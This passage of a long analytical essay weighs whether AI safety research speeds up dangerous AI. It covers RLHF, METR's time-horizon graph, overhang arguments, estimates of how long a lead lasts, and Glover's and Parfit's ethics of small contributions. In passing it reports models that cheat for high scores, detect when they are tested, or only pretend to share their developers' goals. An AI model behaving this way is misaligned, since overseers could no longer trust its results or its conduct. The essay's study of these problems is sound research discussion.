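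Ngo doubts that the people who made this argument at the time were sincere. If they were afraid of reinforcement learning, he says, they had a strong reason not to pioneer RLHF, but safety researchers at all three companies scaled up language models and then added it. He also thinks language models turned out to be a crucial bottleneck, so working on them advanced capabilities very directly. Marks could still be right even if both points are true, because an AI that reasons in English is easier to monitor than one that doesn't, whatever its developers' motives were. However, companies have since gone back to training their models heavily with reinforcement learning, so the field may have ended up with part of the danger that language models were supposed to avoid.

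A second defence is that safety-minded companies behave better than the ones that would have taken their place. The clearest example is Anthropic's decision not to release Claude before ChatGPT, for which Ngo gives the company credit. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a working chatbot and held it back to avoid speeding up the race. This probably delayed the public's discovery of chatbots by a few months, until OpenAI released ChatGPT. One commenter wondered whether holding Claude back was a good thing, since Anthropic might now have more influence over the public and politicians if Claude had come first.

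*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* says that Anthropic had half-promised not to release models more capable than its competitors', and that it stopped holding back in June 2024. Another participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay thought the founding of Anthropic had also left the field with fewer safety researchers, since about 90% of the company's staff now work on capabilities and many might otherwise have worked on alignment.

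Neither defence changes how much the companies sped up AI. If their founders brought AGI forward by five months and also made it less dangerous, they may have done more good than harm, but the five months still count as a harm.

### A history without a safety community

In *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* (2025), David Manheim imagines what would have happened if nobody had worried about AI. In his story, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become concerned, and AGI remains a subject for science fiction. People first learn about language models in a "productivity spring" in 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT was actually released.

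Manheim accepts that the safety-minded companies accelerated progress, but thinks people who blame Yudkowsky or effective altruism for this overlook the other things those companies did. In his alternative history, engineers still find techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, because these work. But the engineers treat a model's misbehaviour as an ordinary error rate and reduce it with more testing, and nobody asks whether a much more capable system might pursue goals of its own.

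A reader objected that somebody else would have set history back on a similar course. The reader argued that companies selling companion chatbots, such as Replika, would have wanted their chatbots to help with essays and homework, and so would have had to make them larger. When chatbots harmed users, the reader said, politicians would have asked what values the chatbots had. Manheim answered that Replika's original technology didn't scale well, and that the company replaced it with a model based on GPT-2. The reader then conceded that public concern about companion chatbots probably wouldn't have produced anything like the safety community.

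Google's research is a stronger objection to the 2025 date. Google had the transformer in 2017, BERT in 2018 and a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters in January 2020. Some of its researchers wanted to release a chatbot and left when the company wouldn't. It is hard to believe that the public would have heard nothing about this work until 2025, unless Google would have lost interest without OpenAI's example.

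Manheim is wary of building arguments on "fictional evidence", and his story can't establish how long the delay would have been. It is more useful as an illustration that the value of extra time depends on having safety researchers to use it. The rough rule for converting lost weeks into lost safety research only works if those researchers exist. In a world with no safety community, an extra two and a half years would have gone almost entirely unused.

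### Measuring what AI can do

People can also attract money to AI by showing how fast it is improving, even if they never train a model. METR, the organisation Beth Barnes founded, times skilled people on tasks such as programming and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *The most important graph in AI right now*, a podcast interview with Barnes, describes horizons rising from 15 minutes to 30 and then to an hour, doubling about every seven months. METR (2026) later reported a roughly sixfold increase in nine months, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

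*Measuring is not enough anymore* argues that this graph now helps AI companies and investors more than the public. It says that people who use AI every day already have a good idea of how capable it is, and complains that a famous venture-capital firm has cited METR's results as the most solid basis for investing more in AI. Another critic worries that, because companies like to beat one another on well-known tests, the graph encourages them to build models that can work on long tasks by themselves, including tasks that could help AI improve itself.

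A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that it is hard to draw attention to time horizons amid massive hype without adding to it, but that the project still does much more good than harm. METR also discourages some of the more excited readings of the graph. One of the graph's main authors wrote in January 2026 that many people overstate how precise the measurements are, and that a time horizon isn't the length of time an AI can work independently.

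We can use the earlier formulas to estimate how much extra investment METR would have to cause for the critics to be right. Suppose METR's work is worth as much as that of 30 average safety researchers. By the rule in the first section, bringing dangerous AI forward by 30/600 of a year, or about 18 days, would cancel out a year of METR's work. If investment has the same diminishing returns as researchers, with a λ of 0.5, METR would have to raise total AI investment by about 10% for a year to have that effect. If the extra money went to the companies closest to AGI and was five times as effective there, as Habryka thought some of the investment caused by ChatGPT might be, a 2% increase would be enough.

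Even 2% is billions of dollars, which seems a lot to attribute to one graph when investors can also see the companies' revenue and try the models themselves. The critics' worry about what companies aim for is harder to dismiss, because a popular test can change what companies work on without any new money. But the companies already had strong commercial reasons to build agents that could finish a day's work, and they can measure their progress privately, so METR's results probably sped them up only a little. The graph's benefit could also be small if most of the people who learn from it how fast AI is improving already want to build AI.

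## Whether an early advance stays early

If an idea puts the field 30 days ahead in 2020, dangerous AI won't necessarily arrive 30 days early, because the lead may shrink or grow in the meantime. A simple way to write this is

lasting shift = initial shift × (1 − c),

where c is the part of the lead that disappears before AI becomes dangerous. If the initial shift is 30 days, a c of 0.8 leaves 6 days, a c of 0 leaves all 30, and a c of −0.5 turns them into 45.

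### Why a lead shrinks or grows

Suppose dangerous AI needs both a new training method and more chips than factories can deliver before 2030. Developers would still have to wait for the chips, so finding the method in 2027 instead of 2028 would not bring dangerous AI any sooner, and c would be 1.

More often, research never stops completely, and a growing supply of chips speeds all of it up. If the field moves five times as fast by the end as it did when the idea appeared, work that once took 30 days takes 6. The idea makes that work unnecessary, so it brings dangerous AI forward by 6 days, and c is 0.8.

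The result is different if AI itself causes the faster pace by helping with research. A field that is 30 days ahead then gets each better research tool, and so reaches every later stage, 30 days sooner, so c is 0. The gain in capability grows because progress is much faster later, but the lead stays at 30 days. The lead grows only if the advance also speeds up the field in another way. For example, a successful product might put the field 30 days ahead and also attract enough investment to make progress 1% faster for the next four years. That saves about another 15 days, so c is −0.5.

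### Christiano's overhang argument

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated language models for longer, slowing progress at first. Once they realised their mistake, progress would have been faster and more abrupt. He expects such effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing AI down, which implies a c above 0.5.

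He makes a similar argument about spending. If companies scale up slowly now, they can scale up faster later because they will be starting from a lower level. He would much rather that the training runs for AI capable of transforming society cost $10 billion than $1 billion. Suppose nobody could spend more than $100 billion on one run. A company already spending $10 billion could increase its budget only tenfold, but one spending $1 billion could increase it a hundredfold, perhaps within a couple of years, and might go from harmless to dangerous models before anyone had studied those in between.

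*What just happened?* also quotes Christiano applying the argument to agents built from language models. If agents are weak only because few people have invested in them, he says, this creates "dry tinder". As the incentives grow, investment will rise quickly and developers will make all the easy improvements at once. He accepts that some progress takes time however much people spend, but still expects more investment now to slow progress significantly later.

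Christiano also thinks most of the effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems that are much closer to being dangerous. With such systems, they can study realistic examples of reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a high score, or of a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. If an early advance shortens the period of weak models by 30 days and c is 0.8, it lengthens the period of strong models by 24 days. On his view, that change might benefit safety researchers.

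### Ngo's reply

Ngo accepts that a bottleneck could in principle cancel out an early advance. But he thinks the most obvious model of progress is that things take time, so doing them earlier lets people do more later. He points out that Christiano himself argued that AI's ability to improve AI will grow continuously, which suggests that early advances compound.

His main objection, which he also raises against bottleneck arguments in general, is that safety advocates have found reasons to speed up almost every input. Some have worked on helping AI researchers get American visas, and others have considered starting a Europe-wide AI project. An overhang argument for one input works only if the others keep to their own schedules. If people bring all of them forward by 30 days, AI arrives 30 days early.

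Chips were the best remaining candidate for a bottleneck. Ngo remembers Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang in computing power, and was shocked to hear later that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Ngo also cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on capital than the world invests in oil and gas production. Much of that money came because AI was improving. Someone who sped up AI in 2020 therefore probably caused some of the chips to be made earlier too, which makes c smaller.

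Ngo also sees a conflict between the overhang argument and the idea of a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster through better software, without more chips. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he says several safety researchers, including Christiano, take it seriously. Anyone who takes it seriously can't confidently expect a chip shortage to slow AI progress later. Someone who gives it a 30% chance, and assumes a c of 0 if it happens and 0.8 if it doesn't, should expect a 30-day lead to leave about 13 days on average, more than twice the 6 days expected from the overhang argument alone.

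Sam Marks, who defends most of Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF, agrees with Ngo about the overhang arguments. In a comment on *What just happened?*, he wrote that they "seem bad or half-baked in retrospect" and mentioned the software-only singularity as a good point against them. His opinion is some evidence against the arguments because his own work continues Christiano's, so he would benefit if they were sound.

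The objection is stronger against overhangs in chips than against "dry tinder". If AI systems become good at research, they will probably find the easy improvements to agents quickly, so making one of those improvements now may save very little time. AI systems that are good at research could therefore erase a lead that came from an obvious idea, even though they make a general lead last longer.

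### What the acceleration of 2026 implies

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which measures how well each predicts some of OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that solved a series of open problems in mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, estimates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

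If the whole field had sped up sevenfold for reasons unrelated to its earlier progress, a 30-day lead from before 2026 would have shrunk to about 4 days. If AI's help with research had caused the whole acceleration, the lead would still be 30 days. So to estimate c, we need to know why progress sped up as well as by how much.

LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. They point out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, described the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have quickly used computing power that it couldn't exploit before. If this is right, the record shows an overhang much like the ones Christiano described. A researcher who gave OpenAI a better pretraining method in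 2025 instead of early 2026 may have saved it no time, because the method would have gone into the same model either way.

The factor of seven also exaggerates how much overall AI progress has sped up. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, which the loss doesn't measure. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement error, though thezvi doubts it. Two broader capability indices don't show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the gap between perplexity and these indices to differences in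 how well models use longer outputs.

The broader measures suggest something closer to a doubling. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a collection of short posts, notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Its author suspects that Anthropic's speedup was the same gain from reasoning training, arriving later, though many people credit AI coding agents for it.

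METR had access to Anthropic's internal evidence on this question, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, 2026). Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. dprkay redrew METR's published graph and found that the data fit a single large jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). The jump came with Mythos, a larger family of models, and dprkay guesses that some of the later acceleration came from using those models inside Anthropic.

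There is better evidence that AI helps individual researchers. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as they had before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. The company's progress may not double, though, because its researchers still share the same chips. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the model abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

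These findings suggest a moderate c for advances that make AI more capable in general. If the pace of progress has doubled for reasons unrelated to earlier advances, c is 0.5 so far. If earlier advances caused all of the acceleration, c is 0. The true value is probably in between, because better AI has attracted investment and helped with programming, while chips have also improved for other reasons. Christiano's "most" would require outside causes to more than double the pace of progress, which may still happen before AI becomes dangerous.

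Work on post-training probably has a lower c than it would if pretraining were a strict bottleneck. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same pretraining loss. Their scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If pretraining had strictly limited progress, the scores wouldn't have risen at all. A better post-training method can therefore make models more capable without any improvement in pretraining, though Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

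An agreement between companies could raise c by deliberately creating a bottleneck. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. If everyone kept to them, an improvement in pretraining would only bring companies sooner to the next limit, where they would have to wait. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but noted that loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Judging by Ivanov's result, a limit on loss alone would at most halve the speed of progress. Safety researchers who improved post-training could still speed up AI under such a limit.

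### How the value of a week has changed

Even a lead that lasts may do little harm if safety researchers lose only a week in which they would have achieved little, and Christiano sees a week in 2018 that way. At the growth rate McAleese estimated, there were about 160 technical safety researchers that year, compared with about 730 in 2026. A week of their combined work equaled about three years of one person's time in 2018 and equals about 14 years now.

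A 2018 advance that sped up AI by a week shortened the period in which AI was as weak as it was in 2018. As with RLHF, safety researchers lose a less valuable early week if their field grows in response to AI progress, but a more valuable late week if it grows at its own pace.

The overhang argument is stronger if late weeks are worth more than early ones. By the figures above, a week in 2026 is worth about 4.6 weeks in 2018. An advance that takes 30 days from the earlier period and adds 30 × c days to the later one is therefore a net gain for safety work if c is above 1/4.6, or about 0.22. So the argument can hold even if Christiano is wrong that most of the lead disappears. But if AI-driven research keeps c close to 0, safety researchers lose the early days and gain little later time in return.

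The same reasoning counts against speeding up AI today. Researchers now have models that cheat at tasks and can tell when people are testing them, so they are in the period that Christiano thought would be most valuable. If AI tools also make each safety researcher twice as productive, a week in 2026 is worth about nine weeks in 2018. A faster field partly offsets this, because at twice the old pace, an advance that would once have saved a week saves only three and a half days. The advance still removes about four and a half times as much safety work as it would have in 2018.

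Later weeks may be worth even more. According to Cornelißen, Pachocki thinks that as early as 2027, AI research could see a burst of advances like the recent one in mathematics, and that work on alignment and monitoring could hardly keep up. Carl Shulman, quoted in a footnote to *What just happened?*, makes the related argument that a pause in AI development would have much more effect later, and that pausing early could use up people's willingness to do it again. Ngo is sceptical of this as an objection to people who campaign for a pause now.

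To justify speeding up AI in 2026 as a way to reduce the overhang in 2028, when each week will be worth more, a researcher needs a larger c than Christiano did in 2018, because the weeks she would give up are already valuable. If a week in 2028 is worth twice as much as one now, c has to be above 0.5. The more AI takes over the work of improving AI, the harder it is to believe that so much of the lead will disappear.

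## What the argument permits a researcher to do

A safety researcher is a tiny part of the capabilities field but a much larger part of the safety field, so the same year of work can matter far more to safety. If there are 600 technical safety researchers and 10,000 people working on capabilities, an average year of work is 1/600 of a year's safety research or 1/10,000 of a year's capabilities research. A project worth an average year of work to each field would therefore contribute a share about 17 times as large to safety as to capabilities.

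Comparing shares makes sense because speeding up capabilities by 1% reduces safety researchers' remaining time by about 1%, and a 1% gain in their productivity makes up for that. Crowding lowers the value of an extra person in both fields, but if it lowers both equally, the comparison stays the same.

Let a be the value of a project to safety and b its value to capabilities, each measured in years of an average researcher's work in that field. The ratio of the two shares is

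(a/600) ÷ (b/10,000) ≈ 17 × a/b.

The project does more good than harm if this ratio is above 1. The table also gives the ratio for a field of 3,000 people, the number assumed to work on the teams that train frontier models.

| Project | a | b | Ratio with 10,000 people | Ratio with 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safety work | 0.9 | 0.1 | 150 | 45 |
| Equally useful to both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17 | 5 |
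| Mostly capability work | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Safety work with a very useful side effect | 1 | 60 | 0.3 | 0.08 |

The comparison favors safety researchers, but it doesn't justify every project. To be justified, a project has to be at least 6% as valuable to safety as to capabilities if the capabilities field has 10,000 people, and at least 20% if it has 3,000. Someone who spends the year making a model larger in the hope that safety researchers will learn something from it may well fall short. Safety research that achieves nothing also falls short, however little it contributes to capabilities.

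Christiano once gave estimates that make b small for most safety researchers. He thought that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored the side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Another 10% working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only perhaps 3%, because of crowding and the importance of computing power. These figures imply that λ is about 0.3 and that a typical safety researcher contributes less than a third as much to capabilities as an average capabilities researcher. The estimates don't cover someone whose idea belongs in the last row.

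### When the company would fix the problem anyway

The table attributes all of the project's benefits and harm to the researcher, but others might have produced much of both without her. Companies have good reason to fix safety problems that customers notice, and will often do so even if no safety researcher volunteers.

For example, a chatbot that confidently states falsehoods is bad for business. If a safety researcher doesn't spend a year on the problem, the company may assign a capabilities researcher to it, as Marks pointed out. Suppose the capabilities researcher would do 90% as much for safety as she would. By taking the job, she adds only a tenth of a year's work to safety but frees him to spend a whole year on capabilities. The ratio drops from 17 to 1.7, or to 0.5 if the relevant field has 3,000 people.

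A safety researcher would be harder to replace if she studied a failure that customers don't see, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. A visible problem may still be worth her time if the company would treat only the symptom. It might filter out the chatbot's most embarrassing answers, while she would find out why the model gives them. Her contribution is then how much more her solution improves safety than the filter would have.

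Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has reasoned similarly about adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it. Work on robustness has usually made image-recognition models less accurate on ordinary pictures. He said that if it ever became the best way to make them more accurate, capabilities researchers would take it up in large numbers, and safety researchers should move to something else.

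Leaving a visible problem unsolved in the hope that its failures will alarm people into stopping AI development may not work. A problem visible enough for a company to fix may not be visible enough to bring about a global pause. A few lost contracts could persuade a company to put a team on it, while governments might not agree to a pause without a disaster. In that case, development would continue despite the researcher's decision to stay away, and the company would make whatever repair is cheapest.

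*What just happened?* accuses people at AI companies of motivated reasoning about what would have happened without their alignment work. One form of this is to assume that the benefits depended on their work but the harms would have happened anyway. To avoid this, the researcher who fixed the chatbot should decide who would have replaced her, and how long that person would have taken, before she estimates the benefit or the harm.

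### When many people reason alike

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover distinguishes this claim, that an act makes no difference, from the claim that it makes only a very small one.

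He proposes a principle of divisibility for small differences. If a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each is responsible for a hundredth of it, even if nobody could notice that hundredth. In his example, a hundred armed bandits steal the lunches of a hundred villagers. A week later they have moral doubts about doing it again, so each bandit takes just one bean from every plate. Each plate holds only a hundred beans, so the villagers go hungry again, even though none of them would notice the loss of a single bean.

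A typical safety researcher might advance capabilities by ten minutes over four years. This effect is tiny alone, but 600 such researchers together advance capabilities by about four days. Their contributions to safety add up too, so if each project's safety benefits outweigh its effect on capabilities, the same is true of all 600 together. When effects simply add up like this, a researcher can consider her own project alone and reach the same answer she would reach for everyone.

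Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, applies similar reasoning to commuters. A driver who saves a few minutes by not taking the bus may delay a thousand other people by two seconds each, more than half an hour in total. Parfit also thinks it is a mistake to ignore tiny chances when the stakes are very high. For example, a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. A paper with a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by a year brings it forward by nearly nine hours on average, more than half of the fifteen hours that would cancel out an average year of safety research.

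The excuse that someone else will do it is sometimes sound. In another of Parfit's examples, a hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift and save them. Four people are already on their way. A fifth could join them and claim a fifth of the credit, equal to saving twenty lives, but he should go elsewhere and save ten people who would otherwise die. Similarly, a researcher should leave a useful safety project that others will certainly finish if she can do other work that nobody else would do.

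But the same reasoning seems to excuse too much when several people cause a harm together. If two men shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him, each can truthfully say that he made no difference. In 1984 Parfit concluded that each acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together does harm. He changed his mind in an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), where he argues that we never need to appeal to what a group does, because the expected effects of each person's own act are enough. For example, if one man couldn't be sure that the other would shoot, he had reason to believe that his own shot would kill.

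Philosophers continued to disagree about this. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) describes how Jackson argued that people who judge acts by their consequences can safely consider each act on its own, while Eggleston defended Parfit's original view. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepted Parfit's conclusion that imperceptible effects on many people matter, but found his main arguments for it highly questionable.

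A researcher can use Parfit's later view without settling the dispute. Suppose she is one of ten safety-minded people who could each lead a product launch, and the launch will be three months late only if all ten refuse. If each of the other nine has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the rest, all nine refuse about 0.2% of the time, so her refusal delays the product by about four hours on average. If each has a 90% chance, her refusal delays it by about five weeks on average.

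She may also influence the others. If her refusal raised each person's chance of refusing from 50% to 60%, the average delay would be about 22 hours instead of four. Glover calls such self-reinforcing effects spirals. The more people refuse, the more each further refusal matters and the more respectable refusing becomes. He also points out that the weapons scientist would be free to look for more useful work, while his replacement probably wouldn't have chosen a job for its benefit to society.

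So a researcher can still reason from the effects of her own choice, as long as she includes the chance that it is decisive and any influence it has on others. She goes wrong when she treats other people's decisions as fixed even though they are waiting to see what she does or are making the same excuse.

### Choosing on behalf of a group

In *What just happened?*, Ngo recommends a stricter approach, advising people to assume that they are choosing for a much wider group than themselves. Others may copy a researcher's decision, or feel freer to do the same. People who think like her may also reach the same conclusion independently, so her decision is evidence about theirs. He thinks underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it, because someone who underestimates it is making a more important decision than she realises.

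These are reasons to correct her estimate, but Ngo also appeals to the Kantian idea of acting on principles that everyone could follow. This is close to asking "What if everyone did that?", a test Glover rejects. He follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how fully we describe the act. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but if each did so only when an equally good replacement was ready to take the job, the result would be the same as if they had all refused. Ignoring what others will actually do can also be dangerous, since a country that disarms because universal disarmament would be best may be destroyed if it disarms alone.

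Ngo's advice changes little for most safety projects, because it multiplies the benefits and harms by the same number of people and leaves their ratio unchanged. It matters much more for jobs at AI companies. A researcher who imagines that twenty similar people will choose as she does can no longer assume that one of them would take the job if she declined. She has to ask who would do the work if they all stayed away, and how much later. Ngo expects people who think this way to be less willing to join an unethical organisation to limit its harm, or to race because they consider themselves the good guys. He admits that the principle is blunt and may sometimes have downsides, but he would rather apply it too often than too rarely.

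*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his name for a related mistake, "jumping down the slippery slope". Someone who makes this mistake considers an outcome so inevitable that her contribution hardly matters, and then becomes one of the main people pushing the world towards it.

One commenter agreed that AI safety people had made this mistake too often, but asked for a principled limit on how far they should go to avoid it. The commenter didn't think they should refuse to use ChatGPT, or stop talking about superintelligence in public in case it attracts investment. Another participant answered that a five-year-old could draw the line: tell the truth, don't accelerate capabilities and don't found companies that do. A researcher can use this rule to decide whether to start a company, but not whether to publish a safety method that also improves chatbots.

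### Avoiding side effects, weighing them or keeping them private

Hendrycks and his co-author Thomas Woodside want safety researchers to keep capability externalities to a minimum. They recommend measuring a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety, because intuition is unreliable. They use anomaly detection to show that ordinary progress isn't enough. If the existing trend continued until image-recognition models were perfectly accurate, a model would rate an unusual image as more suspicious than a normal one only about 88% of the time. Researchers have to improve anomaly detection separately, and many have done so without making the models more capable.

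They would be readier to make an exception for an advance in capabilities if safety research ever became impossible without it. But they see no need to spend years on general capabilities before starting on a safety problem. Since training models on people's preferences usually fails their test, they suggest teaching models about ethics and human values instead.

Christiano prefers to weigh each case. In a direct exchange with Hendrycks after the release of ChatGPT, he said that following the rule would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He proposed judging work by

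safety progress − X × acceleration,

where X is the cost of a unit of acceleration. Ranking projects by the ratio of safety to capabilities can't be right, he argued, because one unit of safety progress with no side effects would then beat ten units of safety with one of capabilities. He thought the second project was better, taking a unit to be something that requires about the same amount of labour to discover.

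By his formula, the project with ten units is better whenever X is below 9. In the calculation with 600 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, a unit of capabilities work offsets only 0.06 units of safety work. The cautious project would be better only if that unit sped up AI more than 150 times as much as average capabilities work. A researcher can therefore use the ratio in the table above to judge whether a project does more good than harm, but not to judge which of several good projects is best.

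Hendrycks replied that even if the goal is to improve safety relative to capabilities, pursuing it directly may lead to bad decisions. He argued that researchers are uncertain about the effects of their work, companies compete, and people deceive themselves when making models more capable is highly rewarded, so a large safety field needs a rule that its members can check. As an example of what happens without such a rule, he said that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT had helped ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which brought billions of dollars into AI. Christiano answered that critics should object to the way OpenAI had released ChatGPT and attracted so much attention, rather than to safety research that makes products more useful.

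They also disagreed about which subjects have side effects. Hendrycks considered most work on robustness, transparency and honesty safe. Christiano said unreliability was a major obstacle to selling AI and confident false statements were an even clearer one, so progress on either would make products more valuable. Hendrycks replied that he meant honesty in the narrow sense, not accuracy. He said he couldn't name a leading model that owed its accuracy to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another participant expected interpretability research to inspire better model designs and cited a December 2022 paper as an early sign.

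Much of this disagreement was about what to count. Hendrycks counted general abilities that researchers can measure, such as reasoning and planning, but not everything that makes a product more valuable. He thought the extra sales from a safer product had a very small effect compared with direct work on capabilities. Christiano complained that people were using "capabilities" for anything that made AI more valuable in the short term. If commercial value matters mainly through the investment it attracts, as in the dispute over ChatGPT, a test of general abilities will miss some of the harm.

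Christiano's method gives less support to some kinds of capabilities work. He had more sympathy for the view that researchers shouldn't build larger models just to study safety problems sooner. They would be advancing capabilities deliberately, so the effect would be larger. Much of the safety work could also wait until others had built such models, because the easy discoveries would still remain to be made. He found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for building them anyway unpersuasive.

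His approach seems better for a researcher who can reasonably estimate both effects. The rule is more useful when she can't, or when she is choosing between two projects that would help safety about equally. A funder can also apply the rule more easily to hundreds of applications, but would reject some of the most useful safety research along with the most harmful if they applied it strictly.

A researcher can also do a project and withhold only the results that would mainly help capabilities, as Janus and Kulveit's group did. Suppose that others would take a year to find a result, and 0.1% of the field's progress in that time would depend on it. Publishing it would bring dangerous AI forward by about nine hours, so 600 safety researchers would lose about seven months of work in total. If reading the paper would save fifty of them a week each, they would gain nearly a year of work, and she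 should publish. If 1% of the field's progress would depend on the result, the loss rises to about six years, and she should keep it to herself or show it only to people she trusts.

A result stays secret only if no one who has it publishes it. Suppose ten people have independently found a result that would be harmful to publish. If each has an 80% chance of recognizing the harm, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them publishes it. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. The person most likely to publish is the one who most underestimates the harm, so a researcher who disagrees with several careful colleagues should take their caution seriously.

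### Bias in judging what would have happened

All of these policies except a strict rule depend on the researcher's estimate of what would have happened without her, and she usually stands to gain from a particular answer. Ngo compares arguments about marginal impact to those of an investor who buys into what he believes is a bubble and promises to sell before it bursts. His success depends on other people who are trying to do the same thing, and his buying makes the bubble bigger. Ngo doesn't trust himself, or almost anyone else in the field, to think clearly about such cases.

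In an example from his own past, he reread an old post that questioned the alignment community's attitude to AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, which he later joined largely for the money, prestige and closeness to power. His experience suggests that a possible employer can influence someone before she has applied for a job, though it doesn't show that every favourable estimate is biased.

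He expects the same problem with attempts to automate alignment research, because an AI system that is good at alignment research will probably be good at capabilities research too. He says people justify the work by considering its effects in cases where a system is good at the first but not the second. A researcher can justify almost any project by considering only the cases where it helps safety and not capabilities. He can easily imagine that researchers trying to automate alignment research a few years earlier would have invented reasoning models.

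Bias can also make people exaggerate the harm they do. In his exchange with Hendrycks, Christiano said the safety community tends to overestimate the importance of its own research, and that people who discuss side effects often don't know the facts of the case. Believing that one's unpublished idea could change history is flattering. Glover criticises a related kind of vanity, in which a person keeps his own hands clean even though others suffer as a result.

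People can choose convenient fixed rules just as they can choose convenient estimates, but some participants in the discussion of Ngo's work thought a rule was harder to bend once a community had adopted it. Someone who wants to join an AI company can always find new evidence that joining would be good for the world, but would find it more awkward to explain to friends why a promise no longer applies. Ngo suggests that people facing complicated decisions should state the beliefs their choice depends on, and admit it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Before starting a capability contribution, a researcher could write down who else she thinks would do the work and by what date.

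Rewards make the bias worse. A researcher who publishes a popular method gets citations and job offers, even if the method does more harm than good. If she drops the project, she gets almost no credit, as Kulveit complained. Over time, the people who go ahead gain influence over what the field considers acceptable, while those who hold back may leave it. Funders could give researchers long-term funding that doesn't depend on how much they publish, so that dropping a project would hurt their careers less. This would probably work better than offering grants to researchers who abandon promising but harmful projects, because some people would propose harmful projects just to be paid for abandoning them.
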